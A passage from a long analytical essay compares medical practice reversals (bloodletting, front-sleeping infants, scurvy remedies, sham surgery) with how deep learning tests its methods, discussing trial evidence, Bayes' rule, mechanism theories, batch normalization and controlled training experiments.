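John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical research, told Ipaktchian (2012) that many failed practices had entered medicine long ago on little or no evidence. Practices that begin with a good trial seem to do better. *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, compared the results of 408 trials from 2002 to 2005 that were relevant to family doctors with the evidence available in 2019. Later research had contradicted only 35 (9 per cent).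 In 18 of these, a treatment that had seemed to work turned out not to, and in the other 17 the later result was more favourable than the first. The true rate is probably higher, because results that nobody had rechecked counted as not reversed.

### Failed trials and missing evidence

A practice that fails a trial may still work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count regular mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because of a trial with 160,921 participants. After about eleven years, the death rate from breast cancer was 17 per cent lower in the group offered screening. The uncertainty ranged from a 34 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase, so the result was compatible with a large benefit but did not establish one.

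The case against compression stockings after a stroke is much stronger. Doctors used them to prevent blood clots in the legs, and national guidelines recommended them. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those with thigh-length stockings developed a clot, compared with 10.5 per cent of those without. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5 per cent compared with 1 per cent.

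Howick and colleagues checked how many medical treatments have good evidence in their favour, using a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical research. The sample included 1,567 treatments that researchers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment. Only 87 of them (5.6 per cent) had high-quality evidence of a benefit and were considered effective by the reviewers.

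For most of the other 94 per cent, the evidence was too weak to tell whether they work. Only 158 treatments had high-quality evidence on the main outcome, and the 87 effective ones make up 55 per cent of those. The sample mixes new treatments with old ones, so this is not a reversal rate, but it is much less gloomy than the paper's title suggests. More worryingly, the reviews had measured harms for only 37 per cent of the treatments. A harmful treatment can keep a good record even after a trial if nobody measures the harms.

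### Real and sham operations

Surgery is especially hard to judge from experience, because patients usually have an operation when their symptoms are bad, and they know they have had one. In a sham-controlled trial, surgeons operate on every patient, but for some they leave out the step that is supposed to help. They don't tell any of the patients which operation they had.

Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues (2014), in *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery*, found 53 placebo-controlled trials of surgery. Patients improved after the sham operation in 39 of them (74 per cent). The real operation did no better than the sham in 27 trials (51 per cent) and did better in the other 26, though generally by a small margin. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, used a narrower definition of surgery and found only ten trials, eight of which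 did not show that the operation was better than the placebo.

The 53 trials covered only less invasive procedures, and none involved opening the abdomen, chest or skull, so the results don't mean that half of all surgery is useless. Surgeons wouldn't perform a sham operation for a burst appendix, because they expect the real one to save the patient's life.

Patients who had a sham operation may have improved for reasons that had little to do with believing in surgery. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* compares trials that used a sham operation with trials whose control patients had no operation. The measured benefit of surgery differed between the two kinds of trial by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point pain scale. Most of the improvement after a sham operation would therefore have happened anyway, through natural recovery, regression to the mean or other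 care.

A trial without a sham operation can also cast doubt on a surgery. American surgeons were trimming a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, in more than 465,000 patients a year. One trial, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues list as a reversal, enrolled patients who had both a tear and arthritis, and compared surgery with starting with physical therapy. After six months, the groups differed by 2.4 points on a scale of physical function, a gap that chance could easily explain. Surgery showed no clear advantage, even though any placebo effect of having an operation would have favoured it.

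### Laying babies on their fronts

Advice about how babies should sleep shows how long a harmful practice can outlast the evidence against it. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues examined 83 books and pamphlets available to British parents between 1940 and 2002 (*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, 2005). The first to recommend laying babies on their fronts dates from 1943, and from 1954 a substantial proportion did. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended laying babies on their backs in the 1955 edition of his manual, but on their fronts in 1956. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Nobody had tested the claim about choking, and Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for it.

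A warning had already come in 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that two-thirds of the babies who had supposedly suffocated were found face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A short-lived health campaign against front sleeping followed. In 1945 Woolley, a paediatrician, placed various coverings, including layers of blankets, over babies' faces and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. This was evidence against suffocation, but it did not explain why so many of the dead babies were lying on their fronts.

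Doctors later called such deaths sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) when they could find no cause. Two studies, published in 1965 and 1970, compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of healthy babies. When Gilbert and colleagues combined them decades later, the odds of death were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The estimate was rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.5, but it was enough to justify more research.

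Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and the second study's author doubted his own result. No further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several researchers had collected data. One large American study found that 85 per cent of the babies who died had been on their fronts. Its author claimed that this was normal for the community, but gave no figures for living babies.

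After 1988, no book in the sample favoured putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The harmful advice had lasted 45 years, including 18 after the published evidence was strong enough to justify a warning. Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991, but the books did not consistently recommend the back, the safest position, until 1995.

After such campaigns, SIDS fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries. AAFP's *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that in some countries the fall began before the campaigns, so they may not explain all of it. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had 11,000 excess deaths between 1974 and 1991, or nearly twelve a week. They assume that without the bad advice the rate would have been 0.6 deaths per thousand births, as it was in the year after the campaign.

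Parents and doctors had almost no chance of noticing the danger themselves. If the death rate is 0.6 per thousand for babies who sleep on their backs and three times that for babies who sleep on their fronts, more than 998 in a thousand survive in either position.

Recommending front sleeping may also have made it look safer than it was. It was associated with about 3 times the odds of death in studies from before the advice changed, and about 7 times in later studies. Gilbert and colleagues think this is because families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS for other reasons. While experts recommended front sleeping, many low-risk babies slept that way, which hid part of the harm. After the advice changed, the babies who still slept on their fronts were more often high-risk. Biased reporting by bereaved parents could also explain some of the difference. But if Gilbert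 and colleagues are right, any treatment can look better simply because experts recommend it.

### How practices are selected for testing

The practices tested in randomised trials are not a random sample, because a trial is ethical only if the researchers don't already know which treatment is better (University of South Florida, 2012). If they are right to be unsure, new treatments should beat established ones about half the time. Cochrane examined 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients and found that new treatments did better slightly more than half the time. This result reflects how researchers choose their questions as much as how good new treatments are.

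The same selection can inflate the reversal rate, because researchers don't test obviously useful practices such as setting a broken leg. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 200 are useless. Researchers have a rough idea of which are doubtful, so they test 100 of the useless ones and 100 of the 800 useful ones. Half of the tested practices fail, although only a fifth of all practices are useless.

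Journals also select which trials to publish. In the survey by Prasad and colleagues, new treatments beat the standard one in 756 of 981 articles (77 per cent), a far higher share than in Cochrane's sample. The journal's editors probably preferred trials where something new worked. They may also have preferred trials that overturned a common practice, since such results are surprising, and this would inflate the reversal rate further.

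Other kinds of selection hide failures. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of negative trials never appear in the literature. Companies also have little reason to test a product that already sells. Trials funded solely by industry made up 9 per cent of those behind the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues identified, compared with 35 to 49 per cent for industry-funded research on a large public register of trials.

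Experts' doubt is also an unreliable guide to which practices need testing. Few physicians doubted bleeding when Patin used it, and few paediatricians in the 1970s doubted putting babies to sleep on their fronts. In *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) found only 11 reversed recommendations across 129 guidelines on digestive and liver diseases that had gone through at least two editions. Ten of the 11 reversals came with new evidence. A bad recommendation that nobody retests will usually appear again in the next edition.

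The reversal surveys show that failure is common among the practices researchers test, even in modern medicine, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all medical practices is useless.

LeCun's list of successful inventions has a more severe selection problem. If inventors built a hundred kinds of machine without a theory and only ten worked, a list of those ten would look just as impressive as if none had failed. A list of bloodletting, mercury and front sleeping is equally one-sided, because it includes only practices that failed.

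The historical record may also be biased. People soon scrap and forget an engine that doesn't pump water, so engineering history consists largely of machines that worked. But a useless treatment can survive for centuries and generate a large literature. Someone who compares famous inventions with famous treatments will therefore tend to overestimate how often engineering without theory succeeds and how often medicine without theory fails.

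### What a record of success is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a practice's good record should raise our confidence that it works. Suppose that 20 per cent of the treatments in some field work, and that a useful treatment looks successful to doctors 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 75 per cent of the time, because most patients recover anyway. These numbers are invented, but not extreme for an illness like pneumonia.

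A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two success rates:

0.25 × (0.90 ÷ 0.75) = 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30

Odds of 0.30 correspond to a probability of 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 23 per cent, so the good record should make us only three percentage points more confident that the treatment works.

Now suppose the treatment passes a randomised trial instead. A typical trial has 80 per cent power, which means that it detects a real effect of the expected size 80 per cent of the time. It also gives a false positive for 5 per cent of useless treatments:

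0.25 × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 0.25 × 16 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 per cent.

A trial is much less informative if researchers can choose the outcome or the analysis after seeing the data. *In the Literature* (2013) lists such flexibility among the reasons why published medical findings are often false. If this flexibility raises the false-positive rate from 5 to 30 per cent, the ratio of true-positive to false-positive rates falls from 16 to 2.7, and a positive trial raises the probability that the practice works from 20 to only 40 per cent.

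Ten doctors' weak records do not add up to strong evidence, because the records are not independent. If a useless treatment looks good to one doctor because the disease clears up by itself, it will look good to the other nine for the same reason. If the records were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.2, and together they would raise the probability from 20 to about 61 per cent.

Bad records are more informative than good ones. With the same numbers, a useful treatment looks unsuccessful 10 per cent of the time and a useless one 25 per cent, a ratio of 0.4. A visible failure therefore cuts the odds that a treatment is useful by more than half, while a visible success raises them by only a fifth. Doctors had good reason to lose faith in leeches after the treatment failed against cholera.

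Prasad and colleagues found 284 trials with a clear result on an established practice, 138 for the practice and 146 against. If these trials had 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 165 of the practices would have worked and 119 would have been useless. The trials would have confirmed 132 of the practices that worked and missed 33. They would also have confirmed 6 of the useless practices and rejected 113. On these assumptions, 33 of the 146 reversals, more than a fifth, would be mistakes, and 42 per cent of the tested practices would be useless, compared with the 51 per cent that failed. The correction would be smaller if the trials had more power.

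### The data needed for deep learning

To measure a reversal rate for deep learning, researchers would first need a list of its established practices. They could list every component in the published training recipes of widely used models on a certain date, before knowing which ones will fail. They would then draw a random sample, including components that nobody doubts, and compare training with each component to training without it or with a simpler alternative.

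The researchers would have to choose hyperparameters with equal care for both versions, give them the same amount of computing, and train each several times from different random starting weights. They should decide in advance how large a difference matters and publish every result, including the inconclusive ones. They would also need to repeat some comparisons on much larger models, since a component that helps a small network might do nothing for a large one. If they recorded when each practice came into use, they could measure how long the ones that failed had been in use.

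For the Bayes calculation, researchers would also need to know how often a useless change looks successful, which is easier to find out in deep learning than in medicine. They could make changes known to do nothing, such as using different random starting weights, and count how often an ordinary experiment shows an improvement. If the experiment trains each version once and keeps whichever scores higher, a useless change should appear to help about half the time. To estimate how often useful changes look successful, they could remove a component known to help and count how often the same kind of experiment shows that the model does worse without it.

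Counting how many older methods failed in published retests would be easier, but the count would have the same selection problems as the medical surveys. Researchers tend to retest methods they already distrust, and journals and conferences may prefer a surprising failure to a confirmation.

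## Whether having a theory protected anyone

The argument's fourth premise is that deep learning has no explanatory theory to make up for a weak record. The lack of a theory matters only if having one would help. Physicians who bled their patients had a theory, yet they relied on a mostly useless treatment for two thousand years.

### The theories behind bleeding

Greek physicians developed the humoral doctrine, and European universities taught it for centuries. According to the doctrine, the body contained four fluids (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), and illness was an imbalance among them. Blood was hot and moist, so a flushed, feverish patient with a full pulse seemed to have too much of it, and the obvious remedy was to let some out. The right amount depended on the patient's age and constitution and on the season.

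Physicians derived detailed advice from this doctrine. In the sixteenth century they argued for decades about whether to bleed a pleurisy patient from the arm on the painful side or from the other arm. Both camps reasoned from how they thought the humours moved, and both assumed that the patient needed bleeding.

A physician could also use the doctrine to explain any result. If the patient recovered, the bleeding had restored the balance, and if the patient died, the physician had taken too little blood or acted too late, or the imbalance had been beyond repair. By Bayes' rule, an explanation that fits recovery and death equally well gains no support from either. The doctrine included warnings against bleeding the very young, the very old and the weak, but physicians could not learn from it whether bleeding helped everyone else.

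Later physicians changed the theory but kept bleeding patients. Broussais blamed inflamed organs instead of the humours, and Alison used his change-of-type theory to defend bleeding even after Edinburgh doctors had nearly given it up. In both cases the theory seems to have followed the practice. The physicians had a series of wrong theories and lacked the controlled comparisons that might have exposed them.

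Many advocates of randomised trials conclude that comparisons matter more than theory. Evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s, ranks trials above reasoning from physiology. Its supporters often cite the heart-rhythm drugs that doctors prescribed because the mechanism was plausible, until a trial found they increased deaths. Spock's advice to lay babies on their fronts also rested on a plausible mechanism.

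### Scurvy and Lind's trial

The history of scurvy is the best argument on the other side. The disease comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the human body can't make. After some months without it, the gums swell, the teeth loosen, old wounds hurt, and eventually the patient dies. Most fresh food contains the vitamin, but heat, light and air destroy it, and copper speeds this up. Nobody knew the vitamin existed until the twentieth century.

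Sailors had found a cure long before. *Early investigations of scurvy and the antiscorbutic vitamin* recounts that four ships left England for India in 1600, and that 105 men on three of them died of scurvy. The crew of the fourth ship got lemon juice every day and stayed healthy.

James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, ran a controlled comparison of scurvy treatments in 1747 on the *Salisbury*, where the disease had struck 80 of the 350 sailors. He gave twelve patients the same basic diet and treated them in pairs. One pair got a quart of cider a day, and others got diluted sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. The last pair, who ate two oranges and a lemon a day, improved fastest, and one of them was fit for duty after six days.

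Lind gave each treatment to only two patients, and the two who got sea water were among the worst cases. But scurvy does not clear up by itself while the diet stays the same, so natural recovery can't explain a sudden improvement. A small comparison was therefore much more informative for scurvy than it would have been for pneumonia.

Ulrich Tröhler, in a 2003 article for the James Lind Library, calls Lind's trial "controlled empiricism" because Lind gave no reason for choosing these six treatments. Lind also did not know why the fruit worked, and this soon led him to a mistake. Fresh fruit does not keep on a long voyage, so he recommended a concentrate made by heating the juice for several hours in a bath of nearly boiling water. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin C, and later observers could not detect any benefit from the concentrate.

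A rival remedy had a theory behind it. Physicians of the time thought scurvy was a kind of putrefaction, and the Irish doctor David Macbride recommended malt wort, an infusion of unfermented malt, to counter it. Malt was cheap and kept well. Captain James Cook took it on his second voyage, which lasted more than three years, and lost only one of 118 men to disease. He praised the malt in a 1776 paper to the Royal Society, although his crew had also eaten fresh vegetables whenever he could get them. The navy then supplied malt, sauerkraut and soup, and rejected the juice concentrate as ineffective and too expensive.

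The navy eventually changed its scurvy policy in response to numerical evidence. During the American War of Independence, naval surgeons collected figures suggesting that the usual treatments did little. In the 1790s a fleet with plenty of lemon juice reached Madras without scurvy after nineteen weeks at sea, and in 1795 the Admiralty approved large-scale use of the juice. According to Maciej Cegłowski's blog Idle Words (2010), the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810. Other changes in the navy by then are unlikely to explain so large a fall.

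### How the navy lost the cure

In 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British plantations in the West Indies. Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. But people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits, and many believed that the acid in lemons cured scurvy, which implied that the more acidic limes would work better. The navy's lime juice had also stood in open tanks and run through copper pipes. When researchers tested samples on animals in 1918, they often found no effect.

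Nobody noticed for about fifteen years, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews got fresh food before scurvy could develop. The navy took healthy crews as the sign that the juice worked, but most crews would now have stayed healthy without it.

The failure became apparent in 1875, on George Nares's expedition towards the North Pole. Half the men in his sledging party were sick within five weeks, and some men who stayed on the ship and took their daily juice also got scurvy. About twenty years later, on an expedition to Franz Josef Land, the doctor Reginald Koettlitz watched each man on the ship swallow his dose. These men ate preserved meat, and all of them showed signs of scurvy and two died. The rest of the expedition ate fresh polar bear and stayed well.

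Doctors had recently traced several other diseases to bacteria. Some of them, including Koettlitz, now blamed scurvy on "ptomaines", poisons that bacteria supposedly produced in tainted meat. This theory fitted the polar evidence quite well and even had an experiment in its favour. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an unsigned medical article, reports that Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley had added tinned meat to the diets of three groups of monkeys:

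| Meat | Fruit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From a freshly opened tin | None | No scurvy |
| From a tin left open for some days | None | Apparent scurvy |
| From a tin left open for some days | An apple or banana a day | Apparent scurvy, but milder |

The article treats these results as strong support for the ptomaine theory and asks whether the navy's lime juice was "a mere fetich". But the monkeys that ate fruit would also have been less ill if scurvy came from a lack of something that fresh food contains. So even a controlled comparison can mislead people about the cause if they are considering the wrong explanations.

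Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz to the Antarctic and followed the ptomaine theory of scurvy. His medical staff inspected every tin of meat and threw out the doubtful ones. When scurvy broke out anyway, Scott concluded that amounts of ptomaine too small to smell or taste could cause it. Fresh seal meat and home-grown cress cured the crew. But for a long sledging journey in 1902, Scott had the seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter, which destroyed the vitamin C. He and both his companions developed scurvy.

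Someone who knew about vitamin C could have predicted much of this. They would have expected that heating was likely to make Lind's concentrate fail, that limes might contain less of the vitamin than lemons, and that boiling would ruin the seal meat as a source of it. Lind could not have learned these things from his trial because he had tested the fruit only when it was fresh.

The navy could have avoided its mistake without the right theory by comparing lime juice with lemon juice before switching, but someone would first have had to suspect that the difference mattered. Nobody can run a new trial for every change of supplier, pipe or recipe, so it helps to know which changes are likely to matter. The wrong theories misled people about this. Limes looked like an improvement to people who thought acidity cured scurvy, and some doctors who thought ptomaines caused it dismissed a remedy that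 had practically rid the navy of the disease.

### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much we need to know about mechanisms. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers normally need two kinds of evidence to establish a cause, a view philosophers call the Russo-Williamson thesis. One is evidence of difference-making, for instance that sailors who eat lemons recover more often than similar sailors who don't. The other is evidence of a mechanism by which lemons could bring about the recovery.

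A difference between groups may be due to chance, or to something the researchers failed to keep equal. Knowing a mechanism that would produce the difference makes these explanations less likely. But knowing a mechanism isn't enough to establish a treatment's overall effect, because the treatment can act on the body in several ways at once. Bloodletting, for example, eased pneumonia patients' breathing but may have killed some of them.

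Supporters of the thesis also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna maternity clinic by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Many physicians rejected his conclusion, and handwashing won general acceptance only after germ theory explained why it worked.

Critics reply that those physicians should not have waited, because Semmelweis's figures were reason enough to wash their hands, whatever the explanation. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Jeremy Howick, who led the survey of Cochrane reviews, has argued that good comparative studies can be sufficient evidence on their own. He thinks reasoning from mechanisms often misleads doctors because they know only part of the mechanism, though he accepts such reasoning when the chain from treatment to outcome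 has no large gaps.

The thesis also has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger one requires researchers to know the mechanism in detail, and aspirin is a good counterexample to it. The weaker one requires only good grounds for thinking that some mechanism exists, which a large and careful trial may provide by making chance and bias unlikely. Phyllis Illari has pointed out that both kinds of evidence can come from the same study. The weaker version is easier to accept, but it differs little from what the critics believe.

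Knowing a mechanism seems more clearly valuable when people want to apply an old result in new conditions, as the navy did with limes. The philosopher Daniel Steel has discussed a difficulty with this, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism works the same way in the new conditions, people apparently need to have studied those conditions already. But checking a single step is often enough. A chemist who can measure the vitamin C in a barrel of juice can find out whether it works against scurvy without testing it on a sick crew.

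### Batch normalization and its failed explanation

In deep learning, researchers have tested and rejected the explanation for a technique that nonetheless works. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which Rahimi and Recht admired and thought nobody understood, in 2015. A network usually trains on a small batch of examples at a time. Batch normalization takes the values that one unit of a layer computes across the batch, and rescales them:

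new value = γ × (old value − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation + β

Suppose the unit produces the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the new values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can learn a different mean and spread if that lowers the loss.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing *internal covariate shift*. When training changes the early layers, it also changes the inputs to the later layers, which are then "constantly chasing a moving target", as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it. Batch normalization was meant to keep those inputs steady.

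Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it and with random noise added to the normalized values. The noise changed at every step, so the inputs to the third network's layers were even less stable than those in the first. The third network still trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

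Random noise is not the same as the shift that training itself causes, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the loss gradient for a layer's weights changed when the layers before it were updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much internal covariate shift as networks without it, and often more.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The slope at the start of a training step is then still roughly right at the end, so larger steps are safe. The slopes were nearly a hundred times more predictable with batch normalization. Three other ways of rescaling the values also made the loss smoother and worked about as well, even though they did not stabilize the inputs to each layer.

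The evidence for this new explanation is weaker than the evidence against the old one. Smoothness and better training occurred together, but one may not have caused the other. A more direct test would keep the normalization, remove the smoothness and see whether the benefit disappeared. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) considers another possible cause, that the technique lets training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately.

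*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives the old explanation of batch normalization, introducing it as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the covariate shift and smoothness explanations complementary, but describes smoothness as easier to test.

Keeping batch normalization after giving up the original explanation for it resembles what doctors did when they gave up the humours but kept bleeding their patients. Unlike those doctors, Santurkar and colleagues could compare the same network with and without the technique, and the version with it trained faster and did better on new images. This is good evidence that batch normalization works, at least in networks like theirs, even if nobody can explain why.

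### Deep learning theory in 2026

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is now emerging, and they call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. They concede that people still discover training methods "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. But they describe parts of training that theorists can already predict.

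Their most practical example concerns the learning rate. The best rate for a small network is often wrong for a large one, and searching for it on the large one is expensive. Theorists therefore write the rate as:

learning rate = base rate × width^*c*

Theorists studied what happens as a network's width, the number of units in a layer, goes to infinity. They worked out how the learning rate and related settings should change with width so that the network keeps learning useful features. With these rules, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a network that is cheap to train and use it on an expensive one. The navy needed similar knowledge about how to adapt a working method to new conditions. But the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues admit that it does not fully explain why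 the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

A second example concerns how large a training step can be. Suppose that the loss along one direction is *L* = ½*aw*², where *a* measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is then *aw*, and a step of gradient descent gives:

new *w* = *w* − η × *aw* = (1 − η*a*) × *w*

Each step brings *w* closer to zero if *a* is less than 2/η, but if *a* is greater, *w* changes sign each time and grows in magnitude. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20. Each step multiplies *w* by −0.5 when *a* is 15, and by −1.5 when *a* is 25.

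When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there while the loss keeps falling, even though one might expect training to break down above that limit. Theorists have found that training survives because the real loss is not a perfect parabola, and once the weights start to oscillate, its shape pushes them towards flatter regions. Calculations based on this idea closely match the weights' actual path. It is still unclear why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

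These are real explanatory theories, but they cover only small parts of deep learning. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade. Nobody knows, for instance, why Adam and Muon, two popular variants of gradient descent, work better than the plain version for large language models. Theorists also can't reliably calculate in advance how steeply the loss will fall as the model, data and computing grow, a relationship described by the scaling laws. So premise 4 is still true of most training methods in 2026, with a few exceptions such as the rules for the learning rate.

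In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, examines how the field manages without more theory. Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigor: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (scientific understanding), and operational (making systems perform reliably through testing and monitoring). Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigor "substitutes for" understanding. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they have well-understood theory to constrain them.

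Nguyen points out that medicine also works with incomplete theories but isn't called alchemy. Deep learning is worse off in one respect, because researchers often can't tell whether to look for an explanation in single units, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. But they can measure a model, change it and measure it again as often as their resources allow, while doctors face practical and ethical limits on what they can try with patients.

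Testing is a good substitute for theory only under the conditions the tests cover. Nguyen notes that researchers have no generally reliable way to tell when an input is too different from the training data. A company that puts a well-tested model to a new use is therefore much like the Admiralty in 1860, which knew that lemon juice worked but not which of its properties mattered.

More explanations won't necessarily help. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate this in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* with a deliberately absurd theory about two well-known puzzles. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. In grokking, a network learns its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. They rounded the networks' weights and counted the prime numbers among them, and the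 count tracked performance on new data in both cases. One could make up a story about why prime weights would help a network, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better network.

They call this a narrow ad hoc hypothesis and contrast it with a broad explanatory theory, whose predictions hold beyond the case that prompted it. Scott's undetectable ptomaines were ad hoc because no inspection of the meat could have ruled them out. Internal covariate shift was a better hypothesis because Santurkar and colleagues could derive a prediction from it and show that the prediction was wrong.

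Jeffares and van der Schaar also want researchers to favour explanations that are likely to be useful in practice. They argue that even if nobody can know this in advance, a rough estimate is still better than chance. But usefulness is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalization to reduce internal covariate shift. Their explanation failed when it was later tested, but it had already led to one of the most widely used techniques in the field.

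## How deep learning tests its methods

According to premise 3, deep learning chooses its methods by a record similar to the physicians'. But experimenters, unlike those physicians, can find out what happens without the method. Other groups can also check results quickly, as Nguyen points out, because code, data and models can be copied. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how often experimenters make a fair comparison, and on what can still mislead them when they do.

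### A controlled training experiment

To test whether a new kind of layer improves a language model, a team trains one version with the layer and one without, and has to keep everything else equal.

Both versions need the same training data, because better text could produce a better model whatever layers it has. They also need the same computing budget, because networks usually improve with more training. A version whose layer makes each step slower should therefore get the same total training time as the baseline, not the same number of steps.

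The team must also tune both versions equally. The best learning rate for the old design may be wrong for the new one, so each version needs its own search over the same number of settings. If the team tries twenty learning rates for the new layer and one for the baseline, the new layer can perform better because of the extra tuning. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warned that papers often credited new designs with gains that came from tuning. They also criticised papers that introduced several changes at once without ablations, because readers can't tell which change helped, just as Rush's patients couldn't tell whether bleeding or purging had affected them when they received both.

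Next, the team trains each version several times with different *random seeds*. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, here the starting weights and the order of the training data. A new seed changes the score even though the method is the same. With five seeds, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Seed | Without the layer | With the layer |
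|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| 2 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.7 |

The layer seems to add 0.6 points. If the team had trained each version only once, with unrelated seeds, it could have found anything from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 0.7. Even with ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval goes from slightly below zero to about 1.2 points if we treat the runs as unrelated.

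Finally, the team needs two sets of held-out data. It uses the validation set to choose the learning rate and other settings, and the test set to score the finished versions once. If it used the same data for both, it would have chosen the settings using the answers to the final test.

Comparisons between models must also use the same scoring procedure. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on a set of puzzle games under the official procedure, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Anyone who compared one of these scores with another model's score under the other settings could have mistaken the effect of the settings for a difference between the models.

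Researchers have often skipped some of these steps. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) examined 121 papers that proposed methods for learning from labelled examples, all from the 2017 conference where Rahimi gave his alchemy speech. Only 55 per cent compared the new method with the best existing one, 32 per cent gave confidence intervals for their scores, and 3 per cent made a formal statistical comparison. Those figures are old and cover more than neural networks. But *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that repeated runs are still uncommon for larger language models. It cites two comparisons that ran each method once, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

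### Why networks do not recover by themselves

Bleeding and mercury owed much of their reputation to patients who would have recovered without treatment. Deep learning has almost no counterpart to this natural recovery, because a network's weights stay the same until a training program changes them.

The closest parallel in deep learning to a patient's natural recovery is the progress of training itself. If an engineer lowers the learning rate halfway through a run and the loss then falls, some of that fall would have happened anyway. But the engineer can save a copy of the network at the halfway point and continue from it twice, with the change and without. A doctor who bleeds a patient with pneumonia can't go back and see how the same patient would have done without the bleeding.

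Progress in the field can also make a method look better than it is. A new model will often beat last year's published score because it has more data and faster processors, regardless of any change in its design. Alison made a similar objection to Bennett's comparison with patients from an earlier decade. A deep learning team can retrain last year's method on this year's data, but Bennett had no way to treat the earlier patients again.

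Deep learning experiments also have no placebo effect, because a network has no expectations about its treatment. But the experimenters' hopes can still bias a comparison. A team will probably look for a bug when its new method loses, and it may not look as hard when the baseline loses.

On natural recovery, then, premise 3 fails. What remains is chance, selection and tests whose answers have leaked.

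### The luck of the best run

Researchers can measure how much luck affects a score by repeating a training run with only the random seed changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats this as the control condition, because it shows the results of "doing nothing at all". The project had compared training recipes as if repeating a recipe would always give the same score. When it repeated the training, the variance between runs was about twice the variance from testing on a limited sample of questions.

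In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses from five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much spread as changing both. Earlier work cited in the paper found that even a tiny disturbance can cause most of this variation. An edit that does nothing useful can therefore change the loss about as much as a new random seed.

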